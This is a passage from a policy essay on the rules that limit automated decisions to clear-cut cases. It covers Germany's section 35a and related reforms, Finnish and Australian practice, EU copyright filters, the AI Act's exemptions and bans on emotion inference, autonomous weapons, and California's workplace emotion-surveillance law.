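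The suggestions changed what the study would have concluded about the speakers. Annotators found four quotations in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data when they worked without the suggestions, and 19 when they worked with them. GPT-4 also appeared to perform better when the researchers scored it against the assisted labels, with its average F1 rising from 0.47 to 0.79. A company that checks a model against reviewers who have already seen its answers will overestimate its performance in the same way.

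There was no expert answer key, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been right. Crowd workers also have less reason than judges or doctors to reject a model's suggestions. Still, people who follow the same model's suggestions no longer make independent errors, and that independence was one of the main reasons for keeping people involved. Reviewers could record their own answers before seeing the model's, which would protect against this but take more of their time.

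### Where the public accepts automated decisions

Surveys partly support the idea that people want machines kept out of contested judgements. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans said it was unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions, and 57% said the same about automated screening of job applicants' CVs. In an experiment published that year, Min Kyung Lee found that people thought algorithms and human managers were equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling shifts, but that algorithms were less fair at hiring and evaluating workers.

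Whether a task seems mechanical depends partly on how someone describes it. Noah Castelo and colleagues reported in 2019 that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, and that presenting a task as more objective increased their trust. A company could therefore win acceptance for a system, without changing it, by describing a contested category as a measurement.

Other results don't match the division between clear and contested categories. In a Pew survey published in 2022, 44% of Americans thought widespread use of driverless cars would be a bad idea for society, and 26% thought it would be a good one. Opinion was more favourable to social media companies using algorithms to find false information, with 38% calling it a good idea and 31% a bad one. What counts as false information is much more contested than what counts as a pedestrian, but driverless cars can physically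 injure people.

People also distinguish between AI helping with a decision and AI making it. In 2023, Pew found that 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, while 41% opposed letting it review applications. In 2025, about seven in ten thought AI should play at least a small role in looking for fraud in government benefit claims. That question did not cover who should decide whether a suspicious claim was fraudulent.

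## Laws that allow automation only in clear cases

Some legislatures have enacted a version of the proposed rule, though few use agreement about a category as the test. They usually look at how much discretion the law gives the official. A computer may decide when the law fixes one answer for each set of facts, but a person must decide when the official has a choice. Similar rules limit copyright filters and exempt minor AI tools from regulation, and the Red Cross wants one for autonomous weapons. These rules differ most in who decides whether a case is clear.

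### Germany's section 35a

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act governs how public authorities make binding decisions such as permits and fee notices. Section 35a, in force since 2017, lets a computer make such a decision with no person involved, but only if another legal provision permits the automation and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, Lexmea's online copy of the Act).

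An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do. If a statute provides that it "may" close a noisy bar, for example, it can close the bar, shorten its hours or leave it alone. A margin of appreciation is the freedom to judge whether a condition holds. Examiners have this freedom when they decide whether an essay deserves a pass, because a German court will check for mistakes such as an overlooked page but won't mark the essay again.

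Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) traces the section to a 2016 reform of tax assessment. Germany has separate procedural codes for tax, social welfare and most other administration. Lawmakers try to keep the three consistent, so they extended automation from tax to the other two. Only the legislature can choose which procedures are suitable, so it decides that a type of decision is clear before any case arises. An agency that wants to save on staff can't make that choice itself.

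However, a decision can leave an official no legal choice and still depend on a contested category. Suppose a statute requires an authority to refuse a permit if a "prevailing public interest" opposes it. The official can't choose the outcome, and a court can replace the official's view of the public interest with its own, so legally the decision involves neither kind of freedom. Section 35a would let lawmakers automate it, although two judges might well disagree about what the public interest requires. Some scholars would read the section as excluding such terms too, on the grounds that algorithms can't handle them. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regret that nothing in the legislative history supports that reading.

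The scholars' argument has also weakened, because language models can now apply vague criteria to a text, often about as consistently as people do. A better argument for excluding such terms is that people would still dispute the criteria, no matter how well a model applied them.

In other cases the law grants a choice, but the circumstances leave only one lawful option. If a fire service "may" order people out of a building and the building is burning, it must order them out. German lawyers call this a reduction of discretion to zero, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that automation may then be lawful. But somebody first has to establish that only one option is left, which can take the kind of judgement that the section reserves for people. A program could establish this only in situations that its designers had foreseen.

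An authority can also limit its own discretion in advance. Suppose a town that may fund youth clubs adopts an internal guideline of 20 euros per member. Equal treatment then obliges it to pay every ordinary club at that rate, and a program could calculate the grants. Officials must still depart from the guideline in unusual cases, such as a club for disabled children that needs far more staff, and the program will miss these cases unless someone has specified how to identify them. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call automation under such guidelines a borderline case. If courts accepted it, an agency could meet the "no discretion" condition by adopting its own formula, though it would still need a legal provision permitting the automation.

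The 2017 reform also requires authorities to consider relevant facts that a person reports and an automated process would miss. This gives some protection against errors like Robodebt's, which came from incomplete evidence, but only to people who know which facts matter and report them.

The consequences of breaching section 35a are fairly mild. Most scholars think that a decision automated without permission is unlawful but not automatically void, and a court may disregard the breach as an error of form. The decision may be void, however, if the computer exercised discretion that the law gave to a person. Lawmakers can also override the section with a later statute on a particular subject, so for them it serves mostly as a warning.

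### Keeping an official at the end

Section 35a does not apply when an official takes the final decision, even if software did most of the work. German authorities use this kind of decision support far more than full automation. Since 2017, for example, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used software to analyse recordings of refugees' speech and help determine where they come from. Origin can matter a great deal to an asylum claim, and an accent is weak evidence of citizenship. Section 35a still doesn't restrict the software, because an official signs the decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop exercising their discretion and accept the recommendations uncritically.

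The EU's Court of Justice narrowed a similar gap in data protection law in 2023. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Schufa, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that a score counts as an automated decision if a bank's refusal to lend depends heavily on it.

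That test looks at what happens in practice, so a token signature at the end is no longer decisive. One critic whom Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite objects that the test could weaken protection. A court can check whether a person took part, but it is hard to prove how strongly a score influenced that person. Such influence can be large, as in the experiment where annotators adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions. Proving it might require a comparison like the one in that experiment, where the researchers needed a control group that worked without the suggestions.

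### The uses so far, and a fee made simple

German authorities have made few fully automated decisions under these rules. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name two practical examples, vehicle registration and broadcasting fee notices. They also list laws on electronic waste, batteries and federal staff travel expenses that permit full automation. With so few uses, there is little evidence about errors under section 35a.

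Vehicle registration is a naturally clear case because the security codes on a car's documents either match official records or don't. The owner enters the codes, and a computer checks them and confirms that the car has insurance.

Lawmakers made the German broadcasting fee a clear case by changing the basis on which it is charged. Until 2013 the fee, which pays for public radio and television, depended on whether a household had a receiver. This was a simple question of fact, but the answer was hard to observe, so inspectors went door to door to check. Since then nearly every home has owed the same amount, whether or not anyone there owns a television. Authorities can look up who lives where in the population register, and in 2020 the German states allowed fully automated notices.

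That clarity makes the fee less fair to individuals. A pensioner who lives alone and never watches television pays as much as four students who share a flat and watch every evening. The Federal Constitutional Court largely accepted this in 2018, because the fee pays for the opportunity to receive the programmes and lawmakers may simplify when they regulate millions of similar cases. But it ruled that people with second homes need not pay the full fee twice, since nobody can use the service in two places at once. Lawmakers had simplified the fee seven years before they automated the notices, so the wish to automate probably wasn't their main reason. Still, the sequence shows that a legislature can make a decision suitable for automation by changing the law, without improving the technology.

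### Sending unusual tax cases to people

The tax code has a looser test. Computers may assess a tax if there is "no reason" for an official to handle the individual case. A taxpayer can supply a reason by writing in a free-text field on the return, and risk-detection software selects other returns for officials to check.

This is abstention, the most permissive version of the proposed rule. Tax offices must also send a random sample of returns to officials, a safeguard that the moderation systems in the earlier audits generally lacked. If officials checked 2,000 randomly chosen returns that the software had not flagged and found mistakes in 60, the office could estimate that about 3% of its automated assessments were wrong. But outsiders can't easily check the software, because the tax code bars publication of details that could help people cheat.

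The social welfare code has a similar but more loosely worded test, so German law allows automation more readily in welfare, where disputes about who deserves help are common, than in general administration. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer see an advantage in the looser wording, because authorities can adapt their practice as technology improves. Under section 35a, better software does not change which decisions a computer may take.

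### Bavaria and Austria loosen the rule

Most German states that have legislated on the matter copied section 35a, but Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 left out the limit on discretion and required authorities to check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. People must also be able to get advice and a hearing without using a computer.

In July 2026 the Bavarian government proposed going further. Bayerischer Landtag's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026) would add two sentences to the state's Administrative Procedure Act. One would permit fully automated procedures and the use of AI unless other rules forbid them, and the other would allow a computer to issue any administrative decision. Neither mentions discretion. The bill doesn't amend the Digital Act, so the duty to check algorithms presumably remains.

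The state parliament has since passed the bill, according to the weekly newspaper Bayerische Staatszeitung. Florian Herrmann, the minister who heads the state chancellery, suggested starting with subsidies, public procurement, the licensing of markets and simple building permits. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the law a "blank cheque" for AI and wanted people to decide wherever experience and tact matter. Horst Arnold, a Social Democrat, predicted a flood of lawsuits that would merely move the bureaucracy into the courts. Herrmann replied that people also make mistakes, including decisions that judges overturn.

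The evidence on magistrates and asylum judges supports Herrmann's reply. Bavaria could test both the reply and Arnold's prediction by comparing how often people challenge automated and human decisions and how often courts overturn them. That would require a record of which decisions AI had made, and Becher complained that the law does not provide the transparency people need.

Neighbouring Baden-Württemberg moved in the opposite direction with a government bill in December 2025. Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Landesdatenschutzgesetzes und anderer Gesetze* (2025) would let authorities use AI to issue decisions, but only where they have neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Both governments were considering the same technology, so they disagreed about how far to trust it or about what discretion is for.

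The most recent reform of the federal Administrative Procedure Act focused on paperwork. The bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), did not change section 35a. Both chambers had approved the reform by June 12, 2026. It will let e-mail replace many signed documents from July 2027, according to Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026).

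A further reform could let permits take effect without any decision. *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the interior ministry had a draft under which businesses could treat certain applications as approved if the authority failed to answer in time. German law already has approvals of this kind. Nobody examines the merits of the case when such a permit takes effect, yet the law's restrictions on computers don't apply, because the permit results from the missed deadline rather than from a computer's decision.

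Until 2026, Austria had a stricter rule than Germany and required a person to approve every decision. On September 23 the lower house of parliament voted to end that requirement. Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, reports that authorities will be able to automate written decisions completely, using fixed rules or AI, once the law takes effect. The government's examples were fee notices and general subsidies. The law also provides for benefits that people receive without applying, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), which mentions Austria's existing automatic family allowance as a model.

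An automatic benefit reaches parents who would never have filled in the form. This makes it easier for people to claim what the state owes them, according to explanatory notes published by Parlament Österreich. The impact assessment from Parlament Österreich adds that the risks depend on the data each procedure uses, so nobody can assess them until the matters to be automated have been designated.

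### Finland's written rules

Since May 2023, Finnish law has said that an authority may automate a type of decision if it concludes beforehand that no part of it needs case-by-case consideration. If some parts do, an official can assess those and leave the rest to the computer. In a benefit claim, for instance, the official might decide whether a couple who live at separate addresses are really separated, and the program would then calculate the payment.

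This avoids some of the puzzles in the German rule. A vague term such as "prevailing public interest" would presumably need case-by-case consideration, regardless of how far courts can review it. A choice that the law grants but that never affects routine cases needn't block automation.

However, Finnish law requires people to write the decision rules in advance, so a system that learned its own rules from past cases could not make the decision, even about something as simple as a parking permit. The proposed rule is more permissive because it would let AI decide clear cases.

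The authority itself decides which matters are clear. Before it starts using the system, it must record its reasons in a formal decision. It must also name the officials responsible and monitor the results for errors. People must generally be able to ask for a free review by an official. These duties respond to a 2019 finding by a deputy parliamentary ombudsman that the tax administration's automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis. One concern was that no identifiable official answered for them. An agency short of staff still has a reason to conclude that its cases need little consideration.

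### Australia's guidance and its limits

Australia has had similar advice for longer but has been slow to turn it into law. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which advised the federal government, recommended that computers generally not make decisions that involve discretion, though they could help officials make them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman built on this in guides for government agencies.

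Australian statutes often permit more automation than the guidance does. The social security law lets the head of the department arrange for a computer program to make any decision he or she could make, including discretionary ones. Parliament has given similar permissions in other fields, so departments largely decide which cases are clear enough to automate.

In New South Wales, the revenue office automated a discretionary power. State law says the office "may" collect unpaid fines by ordering a bank to hand over money from the debtor's account, so somebody is supposed to consider whether it should. After the automation, the number of orders rose from fewer than 7,000 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. People whose accounts the orders had emptied, including some who depended on welfare payments, complained to the state ombudsman.

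The office introduced a minimum balance that the orders had to leave in a debtor's account, and it had staff authorise orders in batches. In 2021 the ombudsman published legal advice that the earlier, fully automated process had been unlawful. It is doubtful that staff exercise discretion when they approve a long list at once, for the same reason that a bank clerk who always follows Schufa's score isn't really deciding. The minimum balance probably helped debtors more than the staff approval did, and a computer can apply it because it is a fixed rule.

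A law that allowed automation only for decisions involving no discretion would not have stopped Robodebt, because the scheme's formula involved none. In 2023, the royal commission into the scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with clear ways to seek review and explanations in plain language. The Australian government accepted this and began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

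### Copyright filters and manifest infringement

The EU's 2019 copyright directive applies a similar idea to private companies. It makes platforms such as YouTube liable for pirated uploads unless, among other things, they make their best efforts to block works the owners have identified. A large platform can hardly do that without an automatic filter. But the directive also protects quotation, criticism and parody, and a filter that can detect a song can't easily detect whether the upload is a parody of it.

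Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the duty as a threat to free expression. In case C-401/19, decided in 2022, the Court upheld the duty but limited it. It held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression, and that platforms need not block an upload if they would have to make their own legal assessment to establish that it is unlawful.

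The Court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, had proposed that filters should block only "manifest" infringements, meaning copies identical or equivalent to the protected work. A filter could then block a complete film uploaded by a stranger, but not a review with clips from it. The European Commission's 2021 guidance used the same idea but let owners earmark works for closer checks if unauthorised uploads could lose them a lot of money, as with an unreleased film. Under that exception, the risk of a large loss could justify holding back an upload even when the infringement wasn't obvious.

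A 2021 German law uses numerical limits to help define which uploads a platform must presume lawful and generally keep online while it handles any complaint. The upload must use less than half of another work and combine it with new material. It must also be either short or marked by the uploader as a permitted use. A use counts as short if it involves up to 15 seconds of film or sound, or 160 characters of text, and has no significant commercial purpose.

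Lawmakers have again made a contested category clear by defining it with something a computer can measure, in this case a length of 15 seconds. This again disadvantages some people. A critic who needs 20 seconds of a film has to know that she can mark her clip as permitted, while a 14-second copy of the best moment in a football match may stay up even though it isn't a parody. The harm is smaller than with the broadcasting fee because the limit only determines what happens to an upload at first. People can still decide afterwards whether it is legal.

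Evidence on errors comes mainly from YouTube's own reports about Content ID, its matching system. In the first half of 2021, the system made about 722 million claims against videos. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, about 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes, which implies about 2.2 million unjustified claims. The true number is probably higher, because many people don't know that they can object or are afraid to. But some uploaders won only because the claimant didn't respond. Most claims send the video's advertising income to the claimant and leave the video up, so these figures don't measure how often a rule that limits blocking to manifest infringement would block videos wrongly.

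A correct match can also rest on a false claim of ownership. In 2021 American prosecutors charged two men with collecting more than 20 million dollars through Content ID by falsely claiming rights to other people's music, which the filter had matched correctly. Uploaders also evade the filter, for example by mirroring the picture or changing the pitch, so that it misses a copy any viewer would recognise.

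### The AI Act's exemption for narrow tasks

The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI and puts heavier duties on others, which it calls high-risk. The high-risk list includes tools for hiring, credit, education, public benefits, policing and asylum. Providers of those tools have to manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Article 6(3) exempts a tool on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, and gives four situations in which that can be so:

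- the tool performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

The Act's preamble mentions narrow tasks such as turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicate applications. The exemption never covers a tool that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of their lives such as work performance or reliability.

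The test in Article 6(3) is therefore what part of the work the system does, and a contested decision can contain many clear tasks. This test is more useful than a list of forbidden domains, since an immigration office can use software to sort its post without letting it decide who needs protection. But a small task can have large effects. If the software files a torture survivor's medical report under "general correspondence", the official who decides the claim may never read it. The provider would have to consider that risk and could easily overlook it, because sorting post looks harmless.

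Providers first decide for themselves whether their tools are exempt. A company that considers its tool exempt has to write down why and register the tool in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment and can fine a company that misclassified its tool to avoid the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending the registration of exempt tools to save companies work, but member governments wanted to keep it. Without the register, authorities and journalists would struggle to find out which companies had exempted themselves.

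The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and released a draft in May. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts, so the boundary will remain uncertain until judges rule on some cases. Also in May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how companies use the exemption in practice.

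Earlier evidence suggests that classification will be difficult. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, examined 106 business systems under an early draft of the Act and reported in 2023 that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and 40% were unclear. The draft had no equivalent of Article 6(3), which was meant to narrow the high-risk class. That article adds questions about whether a task is "narrow" and a risk is "significant", and both terms are vague.

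New York City's hiring law shows the risk of letting companies decide whether a rule covers them. Since 2023, the city has required employers to publish a bias audit if software substantially assists or replaces their discretion in hiring. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and reported in 2024 that only 18 had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have used such software, but the researchers could not distinguish them from employers that used it and had concluded that their recruiters still made the decisions. An employer can honestly reach that conclusion, because hardly anyone measures how much a software ranking influences the person who reads it.

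### Weapons limited to military objects

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has proposed a rule of this kind for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In 2021 it recommended banning those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow others under limits on where, when and for how long they operate, and on what they may attack. For example, it suggested limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature.

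Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, an object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use, if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a missile launcher is military by nature. A school is not, but it becomes a target through its use if an army puts its headquarters there. A sensor might recognise a tank by its shape, but recognising a headquarters in a school requires knowing who is inside and what they are doing.

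Even with a category as well defined as "tank", whether a particular tank is a lawful target at a given moment depends on facts that its shape doesn't reveal. Its crew may be trying to surrender, or they may have abandoned it next to a hospital. That's why the ICRC combines the limit on targets with limits on time and place, and wants people to be able to supervise the autonomous weapon and switch it off.

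Under the proposal, designers and armed forces would first choose the target profile, which is the set of sensor readings that triggers an attack. A commander would then judge whether it was safe to use the weapon in a given area. None of them would look at the individual target before the weapon struck.

Air defence systems provide some evidence on errors, because they already respond to fast-moving objects with little human input. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The jet's identification signal had apparently failed, the classification criteria were too broad, and the battery's crew had about a minute to react. Anyone who saw the jet would have known it wasn't a missile. The battery's crew could have stopped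 the attack but trusted the system.

People also make such mistakes without being prompted by a machine. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Both cases suggest that the danger comes less from how a target is defined than from poor evidence and too little time, which a rule about categories does not fix.

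An enemy can also exploit a limit on targets. Ukraine has built wooden copies of rocket launchers, and Russia has spent expensive missiles on them. An army facing weapons that attack only tanks and launchers might move its ammunition in ordinary lorries. This would make the ammunition harder for those weapons to attack, but it might put civilian drivers in more danger from other forces.

The proposal has no legal force so far. *The Science Diplomat* reported that on November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. For now, each government decides for itself which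 targets are clear enough for a weapon to attack on its own.

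## Bans and withdrawals aimed at particular categories

Rules based on discretion require someone to judge which decisions are clear. Lawmakers can also name a disputed category and bar AI from it, as the EU did in Article 5 of its AI Act and California did in September 2026. Google, Microsoft and Meta have each voluntarily limited some automated judgements.

### Four bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain practices whatever safeguards a company offers. Four of them involve the kinds of categories that the proposed rule would exclude. The table summarises the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

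| Practice | What Article 5 forbids | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion inference | Inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions | Systems intended for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | Using a person's biometric data, such as a face, to infer their race, politics, religion or philosophy, sexual orientation or sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
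| Social scoring | Scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if this leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate | Scores that lead to neither kind of treatment |
| Crime prediction | Assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime |

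The ban on emotion inference is stricter than Germany's section 35a, which does not apply when an official makes the final decision. An employer can't make emotion inference lawful by leaving the final decision to a manager, because the inference itself is illegal.

Some categories in the second row are uncontested. Trade union membership, for example, is a fact that a membership card can confirm. This part of the ban covers a category that is clear but almost impossible to observe from a person's face.

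The ban on social scoring is narrower than its name suggests. If a city lowered a woman's score for returning library books late and then moved her down the waiting list for a nursery place, this would probably be illegal, because the nursery has nothing to do with the library. A bank that refuses her a loan because she failed to repay the last one is judging her for a specific purpose. *Recital 31*, in the Act's preamble, states that the ban should not affect lawful evaluations of that kind, and that it covers companies as well as governments. But whether treatment is "unjustified or disproportionate" is itself contested, so a court applying the ban has to decide what treatment the woman's behaviour deserved.

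Much of the crime prediction ban depends on the word "solely". Recital 42 of the AI Act lists characteristics that can't justify a prediction by themselves, such as nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. A tool that also uses previous convictions may escape the ban. The Act permits but regulates high-risk uses, which include tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling. A tool like COMPAS would therefore probably be legal in Europe if it met the requirements for high-risk systems.

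According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines on the bans list further exclusions, including most predictions about where crime will happen. Those predictions can have the same flaw as predictions about people, since police record more crime in neighbourhoods they patrol heavily. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says the ban applies to law enforcement authorities and anyone who uses such a system on their behalf. The ban might therefore not cover a shop that scored its own customers for the risk of theft.

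All four bans have applied since February 2, 2025. Since August of that year, a company that breaks one has risked a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The exemption for narrow tasks does not protect a company from the bans, because a tool that falls outside the high-risk class can still be prohibited, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

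The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left these four bans unchanged and added two more, which took effect on December 2, 2026. One covers AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The regulation also confirmed that the duties for listed high-risk uses were postponed to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028.

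This delay affects emotion recognition outside work and education, which the Act permits but classes as high-risk. A supermarket that uses AI to infer customers' emotions from their faces must tell them and comply with data protection law, but the system's supplier won't have to manage its risks or document it for another year.

### What counts as an emotion

The emotion ban depends on a definition of emotion, which is hard to draw precisely. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, emotions include happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction. They do not include physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a haulage firm may use a camera to detect drowsy drivers. Merely detecting an obvious expression is also excluded from the definition of emotion recognition, so software may report that an employee is smiling, provided nobody uses the smile to infer that she is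 happy.

These distinctions are hard to apply because the same evidence can fit both sides. Drooping eyelids and a yawn may mean that an office worker is tired or bored. A vendor could sell a camera as a fatigue monitor, and a manager could read its reports of "low alertness" as boredom. An inspector would have to check how the employer uses the reports, because the product's name reveals little.

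Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't cover software that tracks where a student's eyes are pointing during an online exam, but it does prohibit schools from inferring students' interest or attention from their faces. The guidelines also define the medical exception narrowly, so an employer can't justify general stress monitoring, or a system that looks for burnout, on health grounds. They don't bind courts, but they are the best available indication of how regulators will act.

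Other gaps are harder to close by interpretation. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies emotions or intentions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban refers only to emotions. A tool that claimed to detect which employees intend to resign might therefore be legal. The Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers tools that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program that mainly transcribes meetings.

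The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes the face, the voice and the way someone types, but not the content of what they write. An employer could therefore use a language model to search staff e-mails for signs of resentment without breaking the ban, though data protection or labour law might prohibit it. Text may well be better evidence of resentment than a scowl is, so the exception is defensible if the ban is meant to prevent inaccurate inferences, but much harder to defend if it is meant to prevent intrusion.

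Whether emotion analysis is allowed also depends on whose emotion it is. A call centre may analyse a customer's voice for anger, but not the voice of the employee on the same call. The employer could still use customers' anger to judge the employee who spoke to them.

European regulators had some power over emotion-recognition systems before the AI Act. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly 650,000 euros, over software that detected emotions in recorded customer calls and helped decide whom to call back. Because the bank had not properly told customers about the analysis or given them a real chance to object, the authority could penalize it under the GDPR without deciding what counts as an emotion.

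### Unreliability and rights

The preamble gives two reasons for banning emotion inference. The first is scientific. *Recital 44*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that the same person may do so differently at different times. It lists the systems' shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues found much the same weaknesses in the evidence on facial expressions. The second reason is that the systems are intrusive, and that employees and students have less power than the people who would monitor them.

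Better technology could remove the first reason, but it would strengthen the second. If a future system combined face, voice and heart rate, and recognised anger correctly 95% of the time in every culture, the scientific doubts would be largely resolved. But a manager would also know much more reliably which employees resented him, and they would have just as little power to refuse monitoring.

The scope of the ban suggests that lawmakers relied more on the second reason. A guess about a shopper's anger is as doubtful as one about an office worker's, but the ban covers only the office worker. The safety exception also makes little sense if unreliability is the whole problem, since a system too unreliable for a pay review is presumably unreliable in a lorry as well. Lawmakers could reply that a false alarm means a short break for the driver but might lose the office worker a promotion. That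 is a good reply, but it depends on the stakes rather than on how clear the category is.

*Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, from the American privacy group EPIC, gives both reasons, calling the systems "categorically flawed" and a violation of fundamental rights. Making both arguments helps campaigners because each persuades different people, but a vendor may answer only the easier one. The EU has to keep its list of bans under review, and a company with impressive accuracy figures could use a review to claim that the case for the ban no longer holds.

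The grounds for two of the other bans don't depend on accuracy. The recital on crime prediction cites the presumption of innocence and says people should be judged on "their actual behaviour". Even a tool that predicted crimes perfectly would conflict with that principle. The recital on social scoring cites dignity and non-discrimination, and a score can humiliate someone even if every fact behind it is true.

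Inferring sexual orientation is the clearest case of an inference that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more accurate. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a classifier shown one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man could pick out the gay man 81% of the time. The pictures came from a dating site, and critics argued that the classifier had learned differences in grooming, glasses and camera angle. If they are right, it would do worse on passport photographs. But a more accurate classifier would help a government that prosecutes gay men, so proof of its accuracy would not be a reason to allow it.

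People can dispute rights as well as categories. A safety engineer and a trade union may disagree about how much monitoring is acceptable, and no experiment will settle the matter. Although a legislature cannot settle what a scowl means, it can settle this kind of dispute for the time being.

### California's ban at work

California has a much shorter version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law forbids employers, including state and local government bodies, to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict their emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). It does not stop an employer from using a tool "to ensure safety", and it exempts some aviation, space and defence work where federal rules or contracts make the tool reasonably necessary.

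The law does not specify a start date. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, California laws generally take effect on January 1 of the following year, so this one should apply from January 2027, and nobody can measure its effects before then.

The law defines neural data but not "emotional state". An earlier draft defined emotion recognition technology by its use of a worker's biometric data and physical state, according to a March 2026 committee analysis by the California Legislature. Dropping that definition left employers less certain whether the ban covers fatigue and stress, but it probably also widened the ban. A "workplace surveillance tool" includes any system that collects employees' communications, so using AI to search staff e-mails for resentment seems to be illegal in California, although the EU's ban allows it.

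The California law is narrower in whom it protects. It covers employees, and its definition of an employee doesn't appear to include job applicants. The EU's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so software that rates candidates' enthusiasm in video interviews is a legal problem in the EU but perhaps not in California. But the California law has no medical exception, though an employer might sometimes be able to rely on its safety exception.

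Legislators dropped several other bans from the bill. Earlier versions published in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) would have restricted facial recognition and stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer religious beliefs or disability, or to draw conclusions from the way someone walks. Legislators also removed the bill's right for employees to sue in their own name, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill. Enforcement now depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

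The maximum penalty is 500 dollars per violation. A company that monitored 200 employees would owe at most 100,000 dollars in penalties if each employee counted as one violation, and a large employer could treat that as a cost of doing business. The text doesn't specify whether a violation is one employee, one day or one inference, and the total could be far higher if courts count each inference. Courts can also award punitive damages and order an employer to stop.

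The act gives no scientific reason for the ban. It puts emotion inference next to neural data, which employers may not collect however accurate the measurements are, so privacy was probably the main concern. If so, a vendor couldn't get the ban lifted by showing that its product had become more accurate.

### Google and Microsoft withdraw labels

In February 2020 Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service, which describes the contents of pictures, would stop labelling people as "man" or "woman" and use "person" instead. Its main reason was that a person's gender can't be inferred from appearance, though it also cited its principle of avoiding unfair bias.

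The same service continued for years to estimate whether a face showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise, which are at least as hard to infer from a photograph. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's ethics reviewers had blocked an expansion of emotion analysis because expressions vary between cultures. The company evidently shared the scientific doubts, but it acted on them when considering new features before it changed existing ones.

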